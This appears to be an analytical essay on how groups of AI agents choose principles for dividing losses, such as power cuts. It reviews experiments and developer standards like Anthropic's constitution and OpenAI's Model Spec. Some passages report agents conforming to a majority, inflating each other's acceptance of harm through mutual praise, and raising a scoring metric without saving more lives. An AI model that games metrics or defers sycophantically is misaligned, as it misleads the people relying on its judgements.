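Knowing what each agent would choose alone may not tell us which outage plan a group of them will adopt. The agents may change their minds as they talk. Even if they don't, the result depends on how they combine their choices. Suppose one agent is utilitarian, one is prioritarian with logarithmic weights and one follows leximin. Their first choices are Plans 1, 2 and 4, so a vote on first choices is a three-way tie. If they vote on the plans two at a time, Plan 2 beats every other plan. If they must agree unanimously and none gives way, they adopt no plan.

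### The income experiment with AI agents

In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, most human groups chose a floor constraint. Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of five AI agents told to behave like college students. Each agent first ranked the principles and practised applying them. The agents then discussed the principles, speaking in random order for a limited number of rounds, normally ten, and voted by secret ballot. Their earnings went into an imaginary bank balance.

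The main version used three Gemini 2.5 models from Google. Two variations used other models, and three more changed the language of the agents' prompts.

| | Highest floor | Highest average | Average with a floor | Average with a range limit | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini models | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
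| Other US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| English prompts | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin prompts | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish prompts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

In the main version, 29 of 33 AI groups chose the highest average with a floor constraint, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups favour the same principle as people but agree on it more uniformly. Seven human groups and three AI groups failed to agree. Of those that did agree, 23 of 27 human groups and 29 of 30 AI groups chose the floor constraint. The evidence for greater uniformity is weaker than the evidence for a shared preference, because with so few groups, either difference could easily be due to chance.

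The choice of model made a larger difference. Groups of Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni) chose the highest floor 14 times out of 33, while groups of US models (gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Grok) did so 4 times out of 33. Maximising the floor is maximin, which leads to Plan 4 in the outage example. This difference is weak evidence for an effect of nationality, because each set contained only three models and the Gemini models, which are also American, never chose the highest floor.

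Groups also failed to agree more often when prompted in Spanish (15 of 34) than in English (four of 34). The original experimenters settled such cases by a random draw. A power grid would also need a default for when its agents can't agree, and at the failure rate seen with Spanish prompts, whoever set that default would decide almost half the cases.

### Why discussion produces agreement

Deck and colleagues also compared how each participant ranked the principles before and after the discussion. The AI agents moved towards their group's eventual choice much more than people did. With English and Mandarin prompts, the agents started with similar rankings and converged quickly. With Spanish prompts, their rankings varied more at the start and continued to do so, which helps explain why so many of these groups failed to agree.

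Agents tend to follow a majority, though they might also converge because they hear good arguments. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of 50 agents that consistently settled on one opinion when they started evenly divided. When enough of them started with the opposite opinion, the group settled on that one. Groups of the same model can therefore reach opposite views depending only on how their members are split at the start.

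Support from even one other agent can weaken this effect. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max, abandoned their initial answers to moral questions less often when they had a single ally than when everyone else disagreed with them. Some models hardly ever change their position. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which simulates a jury, links this rigidity to how heavily developers train a model on human feedback, rather than to its size.

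Unanimity among AI agents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If one agent proposes Plan 2 and three others defer to it, the group has four votes for the plan but perhaps only one independent judgement.

### Harming one person to help many

Discussion can also move agents beyond their initial views. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Working alone, each model rated how acceptable an action was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to seek consensus, and each gave a final rating in private.

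Groups of models rated harming one person to benefit many as more acceptable than single models did in "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. The ratings didn't differ significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

The paper reports its effects as differences in log-odds. The table also gives them as odds ratios, which here compare the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale.

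| Comparison with a single model | Log-odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas in the main set | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Personal dilemmas | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Personal dilemmas, groups of two | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Personal dilemmas, groups of three | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3, the largest effect for any model | 1.65 | 5.2 |

The difference between groups of two and groups of three was not significant. When the models answered alone, their average ratings for personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all on the unacceptable side of the midpoint.

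In one discussion, two agents' ratings rise as they talk. The agents consider a case in which an enemy doctor will kill one of a parent's two children, or both if the parent refuses to choose. The first agent initially rates choosing a child at 2, and the second rates it at 3. The first then moves to 4, the second to 5, and eventually both reach 6. In private, the first agent goes up to 7. Both keep praising each other's reasoning and repeating the same points about coercion and desperation, so the rise seems to come more from mutual encouragement than from reassessing the consequences.

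Agents in groups also had several chances to reconsider, while single models gave one answer. Without a control in which a single model reconsiders its own answer six times, we can't tell how much of the shift comes from being in a group.

Keshmirian and colleagues call the shift a "utilitarian boost", but a group can accept such harm without holding the utilitarian standard for dividing losses. In the case of the two children, all four standards favour saving one of them. They also favour killing one person to save five if all six have similar lives. Even leximin does, because somebody dies either way and the tie-breaking then favours the five. The main objection to pushing someone to their death is a rule against using people in this way, which none of the four standards includes. A group that gave up this rule could still choose any of the four outage plans.

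Research on people suggests that group discussion can make them more willing to sacrifice someone in one kind of problem and more protective of the worst-off in another. Keshmirian and colleagues cite several studies in which human groups accepted sacrificing one person more readily than individuals did. They also cite work by Ayumi Ueshima, Hugo Mercier and Tatsuya Kameda in which discussion led people to divide resources in ways that benefited the least well-off.

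Another test tried to measure impartial concern for everyone separately from willingness to use harm as a means. Willingness to harm rose significantly in five of the six models. The paper reports that impartial concern also rose overall, but its figures for individual models show no significant increases and three significant falls. Elsewhere it describes some negative figures as increases, so this result is hard to interpret.

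The lack of an effect in impersonal dilemmas may be the most relevant finding for a power grid, because an agent that disconnects a district by software is much more like someone flipping a switch than someone pushing a person to their death.

### Debates about hospital patients

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents, based on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, debate for three rounds how to share intensive care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery among eight patients. One agent received passages from a text representing one of six ethical frameworks, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* or an essay by Parfit on priority. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour patients by race, wealth and other irrelevant characteristics. They ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 sets of patients, six frameworks and two kinds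 of opponent.

The measures all start from a need score, which is the share of the resources a patient needs that the patient receives in any amount. Someone who needs a bed, a medicine and nursing, and gets only the last two, scores two-thirds. The utilitarian measure, expected survival gain, is

p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + … + p₈n₈,

where nᵢ is patient i's need score and pᵢ is the patient's chance of surviving with adequate treatment. The Rawlsian measure is the lowest need score. The prioritarian measure is the survival gain with extra weight for patients of low socioeconomic status, which is a poor stand-in for low welfare, since a rich patient may be dying.

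The table shows the average scores of the agents with a framework when they debated an agent without one. The last column measures how unequally they distributed nursing hours.

| Framework | Expected survival gain | Lowest need score | Inequality in nursing (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 0.504 | 0.268 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 0.673 | 0.264 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 0.668 | 0.302 |
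| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 0.743 | 0.227 |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 0.703 | 0.131 |

Agents told to be utilitarian scored 5.17 on the utilitarian measure, worse than the 5.54 scored by agents told to be prioritarian. Rawlsian agents also did worse than prioritarian ones on the Rawlsian measure. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in leaning towards prioritarianism, and they connect this with evidence that language models lean left politically.

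The need score offers a simpler explanation. Suppose two patients with survival chances of 0.9 and 0.4 both need a medicine, and only ten units are available. Giving all ten to the first patient scores 0.9. Giving nine to the first and one to the second scores 1.3, even if one unit doesn't help the second patient. Agents can therefore raise their score by giving every patient a little of each resource. Prioritarian agents left the worst-served patient with a higher need score and spread nursing hours more evenly than utilitarian agents did, so they could score higher on survival without saving more lives.

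The source texts may also have contributed. Mill's book is a general defence of utilitarianism, whereas Parfit's essay is about how to distribute benefits. In one debate the paper describes in detail, the searches that selected passages for the utilitarian agent included the terms "disadvantage", "maximin" and "worst-off protection", so the agent wasn't following a purely utilitarian brief.

There are problems with the data as well:

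- The significance tests compare the two agents within each debate. None of them compares utilitarian agents with prioritarian ones.
- The main text describes drawing survival chances evenly from 0 to 1. With eight patients, the average survival gain could then be no higher than about 4, even if every need were met, yet all the reported averages exceed 4. The appendix mentions separate ranges for different types of patient, which may explain this.
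- The label "acute" means a survival chance below 20% in the main text and at least 70% in the appendix. Agents given the wrong label would misjudge whom they could save.
- Some plans used more medicine than the hospital had. If these plans counted towards the averages, agents could raise their scores by overspending. If they didn't, the averages for different frameworks may cover different patients.

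The agents without a framework don't provide clear evidence of a built-in leaning, though one is still possible. Their average survival gain was 5.45 when they debated a prioritarian and 4.69 when they debated a Rawlsian, so their plans depended heavily on their partner.

Chaki and colleagues also argue that fairness can emerge from debate even when neither agent's first plan is fair. Their scores provide limited support for this. After debating a Rawlsian agent, the biased agents still left the worst-served patient with an average need score of only 0.061. The Rawlsian agents' own score was 0.593, compared with 0.668 when they debated an unbiased partner. These figures describe each agent's separate final plan, so a hospital would still have to decide which plan to follow.

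In the debate described in detail, the discussion made the plans worse. The agents agreed on the intensive care beds by the second round, but their final plans used 50 and 53 units of a medicine when only 45 were available. The lowest need score in the utilitarian agent's plans fell from 0.50 in the first to 0.25 in the last.

### Sharing a burden

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more recent models face a common burden. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have left. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player. The experiment used five models from different companies, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

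In groups of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. When the risk is 10%, this leaves each player with 20 units, whereas contributing nothing would leave each with an expected 36. An extremely cautious player could defend contributing, since a catastrophe would leave everybody with nothing. But four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk, which violates the Pareto principle because everyone gives up units for no benefit. Removing phrases such as "must reach the target" from the instructions made no difference, although most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered.

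These habits make individual players easy to predict, but a small difference in one player's behavior can change the outcome for the whole group. If five players contribute exactly 20 units each and the sixth skips the last round, the pool reaches 118 units, two short of the target, and all six players are exposed to the catastrophe. Huynh and colleagues found that this often happened in groups that mixed models, although groups that contributed more than necessary could absorb the shortfall.

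Agents that can't communicate may also make the same choice for the same irrelevant reason. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) asked each agent whether it would take part in a task that needed a certain fraction of the group. The agents' decisions depended on their identification numbers. For example, when the task needs a third of the group, an agent might take part if its number is divisible by three. If an operator asked a third of all heaters to switch off, and their agents followed this rule, district D would lose all its heating if every heater there had a number divisible by three. Using several models might not prevent this, because some of those tested agreed with one another on 91% to 95% of the numbers, compared with 53% expected by chance.

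All players in the catastrophe game start with the same amount, so an equal share is an obvious solution. Agents sometimes choose equal shares even when their needs differ. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated over resources for projects with different requirements. They asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and in almost half of those rounds another division would have been better for the pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this more often than GPT-5 Mini.

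Unequal burdens may also reduce cooperation. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the same helpful acts were more burdensome for some agents than for others. The agents' stated willingness to help fell by 19% to 23%. In a network of 104 GPT-4o agents, only a fifth faced the unequal burden at first, but the decline spread to agents that only observed their neighbours. The experimenters asked every agent in every round how unfairly treated it felt, which may itself have encouraged complaints. Still, agents that see repeated cuts to D might cooperate less, which would make later shortages harder to manage.

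Developers can also train agents to divide a burden according to a chosen rule. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns how much of a shared penalty each agent should bear. The method improved average welfare by up to 29% in simulations with 3 to 400 agents. It chooses the shares that maximise overall welfare, so the results show how well agents can apply a utilitarian rule, not whether they would choose one.

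### Predicting a group from its members

The experiments on income, moral dilemmas and triage give no simple formula for predicting a group's choices from its members' views. Some of Deck's groups began with similar rankings and became more uniform, so their members' initial views were a reasonable guide to what the group would choose. In the moral dilemmas, averaging the models' separate ratings would have underestimated how much harm a group would accept. In the triage debates, an agent's plan depended on its partner's framework.

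The evidence is also narrow. The groups had two to five members, and most of the models are well behind current ones. The agents had nothing of their own to lose, and no human patient or household depended on their answers. No group in the three experiments had to divide losses among parties whose starting welfare levels were given.

A developer could measure how far a group departs from its underlying model. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) asks a model a yes-or-no question on its own, then counts how often the majority in a group gives the same answer. A second measure reflects how divided the group is. It squares the difference between the share of agents that answer yes and the model's own answer, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the model answers yes and 60% of the group agrees, the majority matches the model, but the second measure is 0.16. It would be 0 if every agent agreed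 with the model.

Tests of this kind have to use the same decision procedure as the real system. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), agents changed their attitudes so little that the decision procedure determined the outcome. In a group of equals, four advisers preferred a safe policy and the fifth eventually accepted it, while a group with a leader chose what the leader had wanted from the start. A utilitarian, a prioritarian and a leximin agent could therefore adopt Plan 2 if they vote on the outage plans two at a time, but Plan 4 if the leximin agent is in charge.

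Forecasts can be more ambitious if they include the interaction between agents. *Physics of Agents* fits a statistical model of how agents update their opinions in response to others. The model predicted individual changes of opinion on new questions and in new networks, and it approximately reproduced the results of whole groups. But it ignores what the agents say to one another. If one agent pointed out that C's figures were wrong, or proposed a fifth plan that spared both C and D, the model could not take that into account.

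## Writing a principle into a standard for many agents

If changing the procedure can move a group of agents from Plan 2 to Plan 4, developers have a good reason to choose the principle themselves and write it into a standard that every agent follows. But naming a principle isn't enough, because an instruction to "be prioritarian", for example, excludes only Plan 3.

### What the standard has to specify

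| What the standard must specify | What can happen otherwise | Most vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | One overlooked party at the bottom reverses the choice | Leximin |
| How to measure welfare | Moving the zero of the scale changes the ranking | Prioritarian |
| The baseline | Each new shortage erases earlier losses | Rules that judge losses |
| The parameter or threshold | Agents with the same instruction choose different plans | Prioritarian and headcount |
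| How to break ties | Agents choose arbitrarily, or all make the same arbitrary choice | Headcount |
| What to assume when facts are missing | The neediest party looks average | Leximin |
| How to check reported needs | Parties gain by misstating them | Leximin |

Headcount needs a tie-breaking rule most often. At four of the seven thresholds compared earlier, at least three of the outage plans left the same number of districts short.

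Suppose the agents overlook a hostel at level 8, which would lose four units under Plan 4 and nothing under the other plans. Agents applying leximin would choose Plan 4, but they would choose Plan 2 if they knew about the hostel. Utilitarian agents would choose Plan 1 either way. They would switch to Plan 2 only if overlooked parties lost over ten units more under Plan 1 than under Plan 2.

Missing data can do similar damage. If D's figures don't arrive and the agents assume a typical level of 50 under every plan, C looks like the worst-off district. Agents applying leximin then choose Plan 3, not noticing that D falls to 6. The standard could require agents to assume the worst about anyone whose data are missing, but under leximin a party could then get absolute priority by withholding its data.

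Each standard also rewards a different lie:

- Under leximin, C can get Plan 2 instead of Plan 4 by understating its level by 11 units. C ends up at 24 instead of 20, and D at 10 instead of 12.
- Under the utilitarian standard, that lie achieves nothing, because only the sizes of the losses matter. D could get Plan 2 instead of Plan 1, but only by exaggerating its losses more than 3.5 times.
- Under the headcount standard, D gains by pretending to be better off than it is. If it overstates its level by 15 units, Plans 2 and 4 appear to keep it at or above the threshold of 25, and both tie with Plan 3.

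Auditors should therefore concentrate on the figures that the chosen standard makes it profitable to falsify.

### Three agents acting separately

Even a complete standard can fail when agents apply it one decision at a time. Suppose X is at 100 and Y is at 80, and each of three agents must place a loss of 30 units on one of them. Placing the loss on X leaves them at 70 and 80, while placing it on Y leaves them at 100 and 50, so an agent that follows leximin picks X. If all three agents reason this way, X falls to 10.

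| Losses placed on X | X | Y | Total | Sum of logarithms | Parties below 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 6.68 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 7.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 90 | 7.24 | 1 |
| 0 | 100 | −10 | 90 | Undefined | 1 |

Leximin favours 40 and 50 over every other result in the table, so the agents have failed by their own standard.

Agents with logarithmic weights make the same mistake. Each prefers 70 and 80 to 100 and 50, because 70 × 80 is 5,600 and 100 × 50 is 5,000. Any other positive priority parameter leads to the same choice, since the two options have equal totals and the first is more equal.

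Headcount agents with a threshold of 25 each consider both options safe, because a single loss leaves X at 70 or Y at 50. If each agent chooses by coin toss, the chance that nobody ends up below 25 is only three in eight. Agents that minimise the total shortfall have the same problem.

The utilitarian total is 90 however the losses are distributed, so utilitarian agents do equally well with or without coordination. Their standard also gives them no reason to prefer a split of 40 and 50 to one of 10 and 80.

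More careful reasoning helps only a little if the agents can't communicate. An agent that realises the other two face the same choice could pick Y a third of the time. If all three do this, their chance of reaching 40 and 50 is only 44%, which is the highest that identical agents choosing independently can achieve.

### A shared record of losses

The agents could avoid the problem by keeping a shared record of losses. The first agent takes 30 units from X and records it. The second sees X at 70 and Y at 80, and picks Y, because another loss would leave X at 40. The third sees X at 70 and Y at 50, and picks X. X ends with 40 and Y with 50 under both leximin and logarithmic weights. Headcount agents reach the same result, whichever party they pick first, because they can see from the record when another loss would take somebody below 25.

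This works only if the agents take turns. If all three read the record before any has written to it, they all see 100 and 80 and pick X. Each agent should therefore register a loss before imposing it.

The record should also include planned losses. Suppose the first agent can take 30 units from either party, but a second agent will later have to take 60 from X. If the record includes that later loss, the first agent takes from Y, and X ends with 40 and Y with 50. If it doesn't, the first agent takes from X, and X ends with 10.

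Research on pooled resources also supports keeping a record. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) study pools in which each member contributes a fixed amount, such as computing time or electricity in a small local grid, and members' demands vary from round to round. One established method makes the smallest share as large as possible in every round. It wastes nothing, leaves nobody worse off than if they had stayed out of the pool, and gives no one a reason to lie about their demand. But it ignores earlier rounds and can be very unequal over time.

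In their example, three members each contribute one unit per round. The first two want two units in every round, and the third wants nothing until the last round, when it wants six.

| | First member | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total demand over three rounds | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total received without a record | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total received with credits | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a record, the third member lends two units and never gets them back. Zahedi and Freeman propose a rule they call credit fairness, under which lenders earn credits and get priority when they later need resources. The third member then receives three units in the last round, made up of its own contribution and the two it lent.

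The choice of what to record matters because another established method, which equalises the total each member has received so far, can penalise someone who borrowed nothing. Suppose members A and B each contribute one unit per round. In the first round, A uses one unit and B needs none. In the second, A wants one unit and B wants two. Equalising their running totals gives each member 1.5 units over the two rounds, so A gets only half a unit in the second. Without the pool, A would have had two units in total. B's unused unit in the first round had helped nobody.

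Keeping a record also gives members new reasons to lie. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no method can be credit fair, waste nothing, treat members identically and always make honest reporting the best strategy. Their own method, LendRecoup, partly gives up the last property. Members can't gain in the current round by misreporting, but they might gain later if they plan ahead. This weakness is significant if AI agents represent the members, because the agents can plan many rounds ahead and test strategies in simulation.

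Their credits also suit members with equal claims better than members who start out unequal. A member in debt has a smaller guaranteed share. If district D needed extra power in the last shortage, a credit rule could make it the first to lose power in the next one, even though it is still the worst-off. For a grid like that in the outage example, the record should track welfare levels and the losses each agent's decisions have caused, and should not treat past help as a debt.

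### Dividing harms through a market

Somebody has to maintain a shared record, which may be hard to arrange when the agents belong to different companies. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider markets as a more decentralised alternative. They point out that an economy of AI agents has to distribute not only goods but also "bads", including risks, the carbon emissions from running the agents, and harm from what agents do for their users. A welfare function could rank the possible distributions, but they think collecting and acting on everyone's preferences could easily overwhelm a single coordinator.

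One proposal builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's auction idea. Every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power or priority for urgent tasks. The aim is to pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. If one household cares about evening power and another about daytime power, each can spend its currency on what it wants.

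The auction would work less well for the four districts. Equal currency would give A and D the same ability to buy protection from power cuts, but A would still start at 100 and D at 12. The auction could pass the envy test for everything on sale and still leave D far worse off than A. Giving D more currency would help, but somebody would have to decide how much more, and that depends on the same principles the auction was meant to avoid.

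Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid better with the same currency, and they cite early evidence that stronger AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They note that people without agents, or who don't want agents to act for them, would need some other form of representation. They also discuss the "price of fairness", the total welfare given up to achieve a fair distribution. In the outage example, that price is 10 units for Plan 2 and 43 for Plan 4. Publishing it for each decision would show the people affected how much total welfare they were giving up under a standard.

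### What AI developers' standards say

AI developers already write standards for their models. Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the constitution favours broad values and good judgment over rigid rules.

Under the constitution, Claude should consider how severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether they have consented to the risk. The constitution includes fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups in a long list of values for Claude to weigh, with no order of priority. It mentions veils of ignorance as a helpful idea but doesn't specify whether the person behind the veil should reason like Harsanyi, Rawls or Buchak. It doesn't adopt any of the four standards, so an agent could cite it in support of Plan 1, which harms the fewest districts, or Plan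 4, which protects the most vulnerable one.

To make the constitution's trade-offs more explicit, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) converts it into 329 separately scored criteria, about 60% of which concern avoiding harm or being helpful. Developers can then adjust the weight of each criterion, but the weights apply to kinds of behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A heavier weight on avoiding harm would not determine whether harm to D counts for more than an equal harm to A, so someone would have to add a separate criterion for that.

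OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The update organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

None of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec is a distributive principle. "Minimising harm" has a broader meaning than the utilitarian one its name may suggest. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that it involves respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. "Care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which might favour district D, though it doesn't specify by how much.

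OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also sets firm limits that forbid anyone to use the company's models to help cause the gravest harms, including violence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the 2026 update leaves these limits unchanged. They rule out some actions entirely, but they are little help in a shortage where every permissible option harms somebody.

Two changes that Mowshowitz describes could matter more for groups of agents. The update prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. Users can also now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, although Mowshowitz notes that this may make little practical difference. When an agent works for district A, a power cut in district D may be a side effect. A shared standard for the grid should therefore require agents to count such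 losses in their decisions, whatever their users prefer.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A case like the four outage plans would be more useful, because the recommended answer would show how OpenAI wants its models to distribute losses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance the document strikes, so this would be a good time to propose such a case.

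Companies understandably leave the choice open, because their models work in hospitals, offices and homes, and people reasonably disagree about distribution. But if agents from several companies run one grid, each with its own broad values, no document specifies which plan they should adopt.

### Whether models follow a stated principle

A written principle is useful only if models apply it. According to Constantin, OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) provides the best evidence on distribution. It tests how three models divide goods and whether different instructions change the result.

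The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind current ones. The experimenters told each model how much every person valued every item and asked it to allocate the items without writing out any reasoning. They used 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things fairly, and 200 randomly generated problems for each setting, with two to ten people and up to five items per person.

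Cookson and colleagues measured fairness with a relaxed version of envy-freeness. A division passes if nobody would prefer another person's share, minus one item, to their own. A score between 0 and 1 shows how close a division comes to passing. For example, suppose somebody values their own items at 30 and another person's at 80, and values the best of the other person's items at 20. Without that item, the other share is worth 60 to them, so the score for this pair is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. The division's score is the lowest score for any pair.

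The next table compares the models' average scores with those of an algorithm that chooses the division with the highest product of everyone's values. This is also the division with the highest sum of the logarithms of those values.

| | Fairness score | Total value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Algorithm | 100% | 86% |

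When the experimenters asked only for a "fair" division, all three models came closer to the utilitarian standard than to envy-freeness. The gap widened when some people valued everything more highly than others did, with one person's total valuation up to nine times another's in the most extreme setting. Maximising the combined value then requires giving most of the items to whoever values them most highly, and the models largely did so. An agent that treated districts this way would favour whichever one reported the largest benefits.

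The pattern had exceptions. When there were as many items as people, the models were more likely to give everyone one item each, even if this lowered the total. They also scored better on fairness in the real problems. Changing the task from dividing objects among people to dividing heirlooms among siblings or machines among teams made little difference, although each description was brief. Listing everyone's values item by item, instead of person by person, slightly raised the total value. The paper is inconsistent about whether this made Claude's and Gemini's divisions more or less fair.

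Cookson and colleagues then stated the fairness test explicitly in two ways. First, they defined it mathematically and described it as a fairness criterion. All three models became fairer, but their fairness scores still fell as the conflict between fairness and the total grew. Second, they presented the same test as a mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or the allocation of goods. GPT-4o and Gemini then kept their fairness scores stable even when the conflict was severe, but Claude still favoured the total.

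This is probably because the word "fair" brings in a model's existing ideas about fairness, which then compete with the stated rule. Telling a model to choose the plan with the largest product of welfare levels should therefore work better than telling it to be fair to the worst-off. But the experiment tested only one criterion this way, which isn't one of the four standards, and it didn't involve losses. *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier draft by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah with different data, found that asking for a named criterion changed the results only slightly.

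A purely mathematical instruction also leaves out information that the agent may need. An agent that sees only a table of numbers cannot notice that C's figures ignore a local outbreak of illness. Cookson and colleagues sensibly suggest that a language model use its understanding of the context to prepare the problem, for instance by spotting likely errors in the data, and that a conventional algorithm then make the allocation. This would also make auditing easier, since anyone with the figures could rerun the algorithm.

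### One standard alone

Developers could write one of the four standards into the reference and fill in every gap. The best argument for this is predictability, because all the agents would rank the same options in the same way and an auditor could recalculate any decision.

The main weakness is that every standard has results that most people would reject, and a large group of agents would produce them consistently. Utilitarian agents would put the whole loss on C and D in shortage after shortage. Leximin agents would impose huge losses on the other districts for a tiny gain to D. Headcount agents would let D fall as far as necessary to keep C at 25. A moderate prioritarian standard avoids the worst of these results, but people who disagree about its parameter have no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

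### A floor with priority above it

A mixed rule could guarantee every party a minimum and tell agents to use prioritarian weights for everything else. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) describes a general structure of this kind. Norms act as hard constraints that define the acceptable options. Within those limits, agents pursue their values by choosing the option x that maximises V(x).

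With a floor of 10 in the outage example, Plans 2 and 4 are acceptable, and logarithmic weights select Plan 2. The best argument for such a rule is that it protects the worst-off firm without giving it absolute priority in every decision. Floors are also popular with people who choose principles behind a veil of ignorance. Compliance is easy to check, because a party is either above the floor or below it.

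The main weakness is that small changes in the floor can have large effects. If the floor rises from 10 to 11, the agents have to adopt Plan 4, however much the other districts lose. Above 12, no plan is acceptable. Sileno and Zurek treat an empty set of options as an unresolved conflict between norms, which usually calls for human intervention. They also note that one can restate a constraint as an instruction to violate it as little as possible. With a floor of 25, for instance, the agents could instead minimise the total shortfall.

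Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, describe a planner for self-driving cars that combines five principles: minimising the overall risk, priority for the worst-off, equal treatment, responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Their work shows that software can apply several principles at once, but somebody still has to decide how much each one counts. The planner distributes the risk of an accident, so it treats the person facing the greatest harm on the road as the worst-off, even though that person may have been very well off before.

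### A different principle for each domain

The people affected could choose a principle for each area of life, or the law could set one. A hospital might use one rule for ventilators and a city another for power cuts. This approach has the strongest claim to legitimacy, because the people who bear the losses help decide how they are distributed. It also fits evidence that people's aversion to inequality differs between areas such as life satisfaction and health. Tomašev and colleagues add that views about fairness vary between cultures.

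But giving the decision to the affected parties doesn't guarantee that the worst-off are protected. If each of the four districts voted in its own interest, Plan 1 would beat every other plan. A and B would prefer it to Plan 2, D would vote against it, and C would be indifferent. The districts might choose more impartially if they voted on a general rule before any shortage, although D probably already knows that it will be the poorest.

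Separate rules for each domain can also recreate the problem of the three agents. If one agent cuts a household's power, another cancels its bus and a third postpones its clinic appointment, each may follow its own domain's rule while the household suffers all three losses. Domains could still choose their own principles, but their agents would need to share a record of these losses.

### Lotteries and referral to people

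When people can't agree on a principle, they may still agree on a fair procedure. A lottery treats everyone equally and requires little information, so parties can't improve their chances by exaggerating their needs. It is a good way to choose between two parties who are almost equally well off and would lose almost the same amount.

A lottery can be worse for everyone when the parties are unequal. Suppose the agents choose among the four outage plans with equal chances.

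| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected level with the lottery | 88 | 52.75 | 23.5 | 8.5 |
| Level under Plan 2 | 92 | 54 | 24 | 10 |

Every district has a higher level under Plan 2 than it can expect from the lottery. The agents could limit the lottery to plans that some reasonable standard recommends, but they would then need to agree on which standards are reasonable.

Referring the decision to people lets elected officials or their staff answer to the residents of D in a way that software can't. They can also consider facts that the standard leaves out, such as a promise of uninterrupted supply. The main weakness is speed. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often can't supervise them in real time. Officials who see cases one at a time would also make the same mistake as the three agents.

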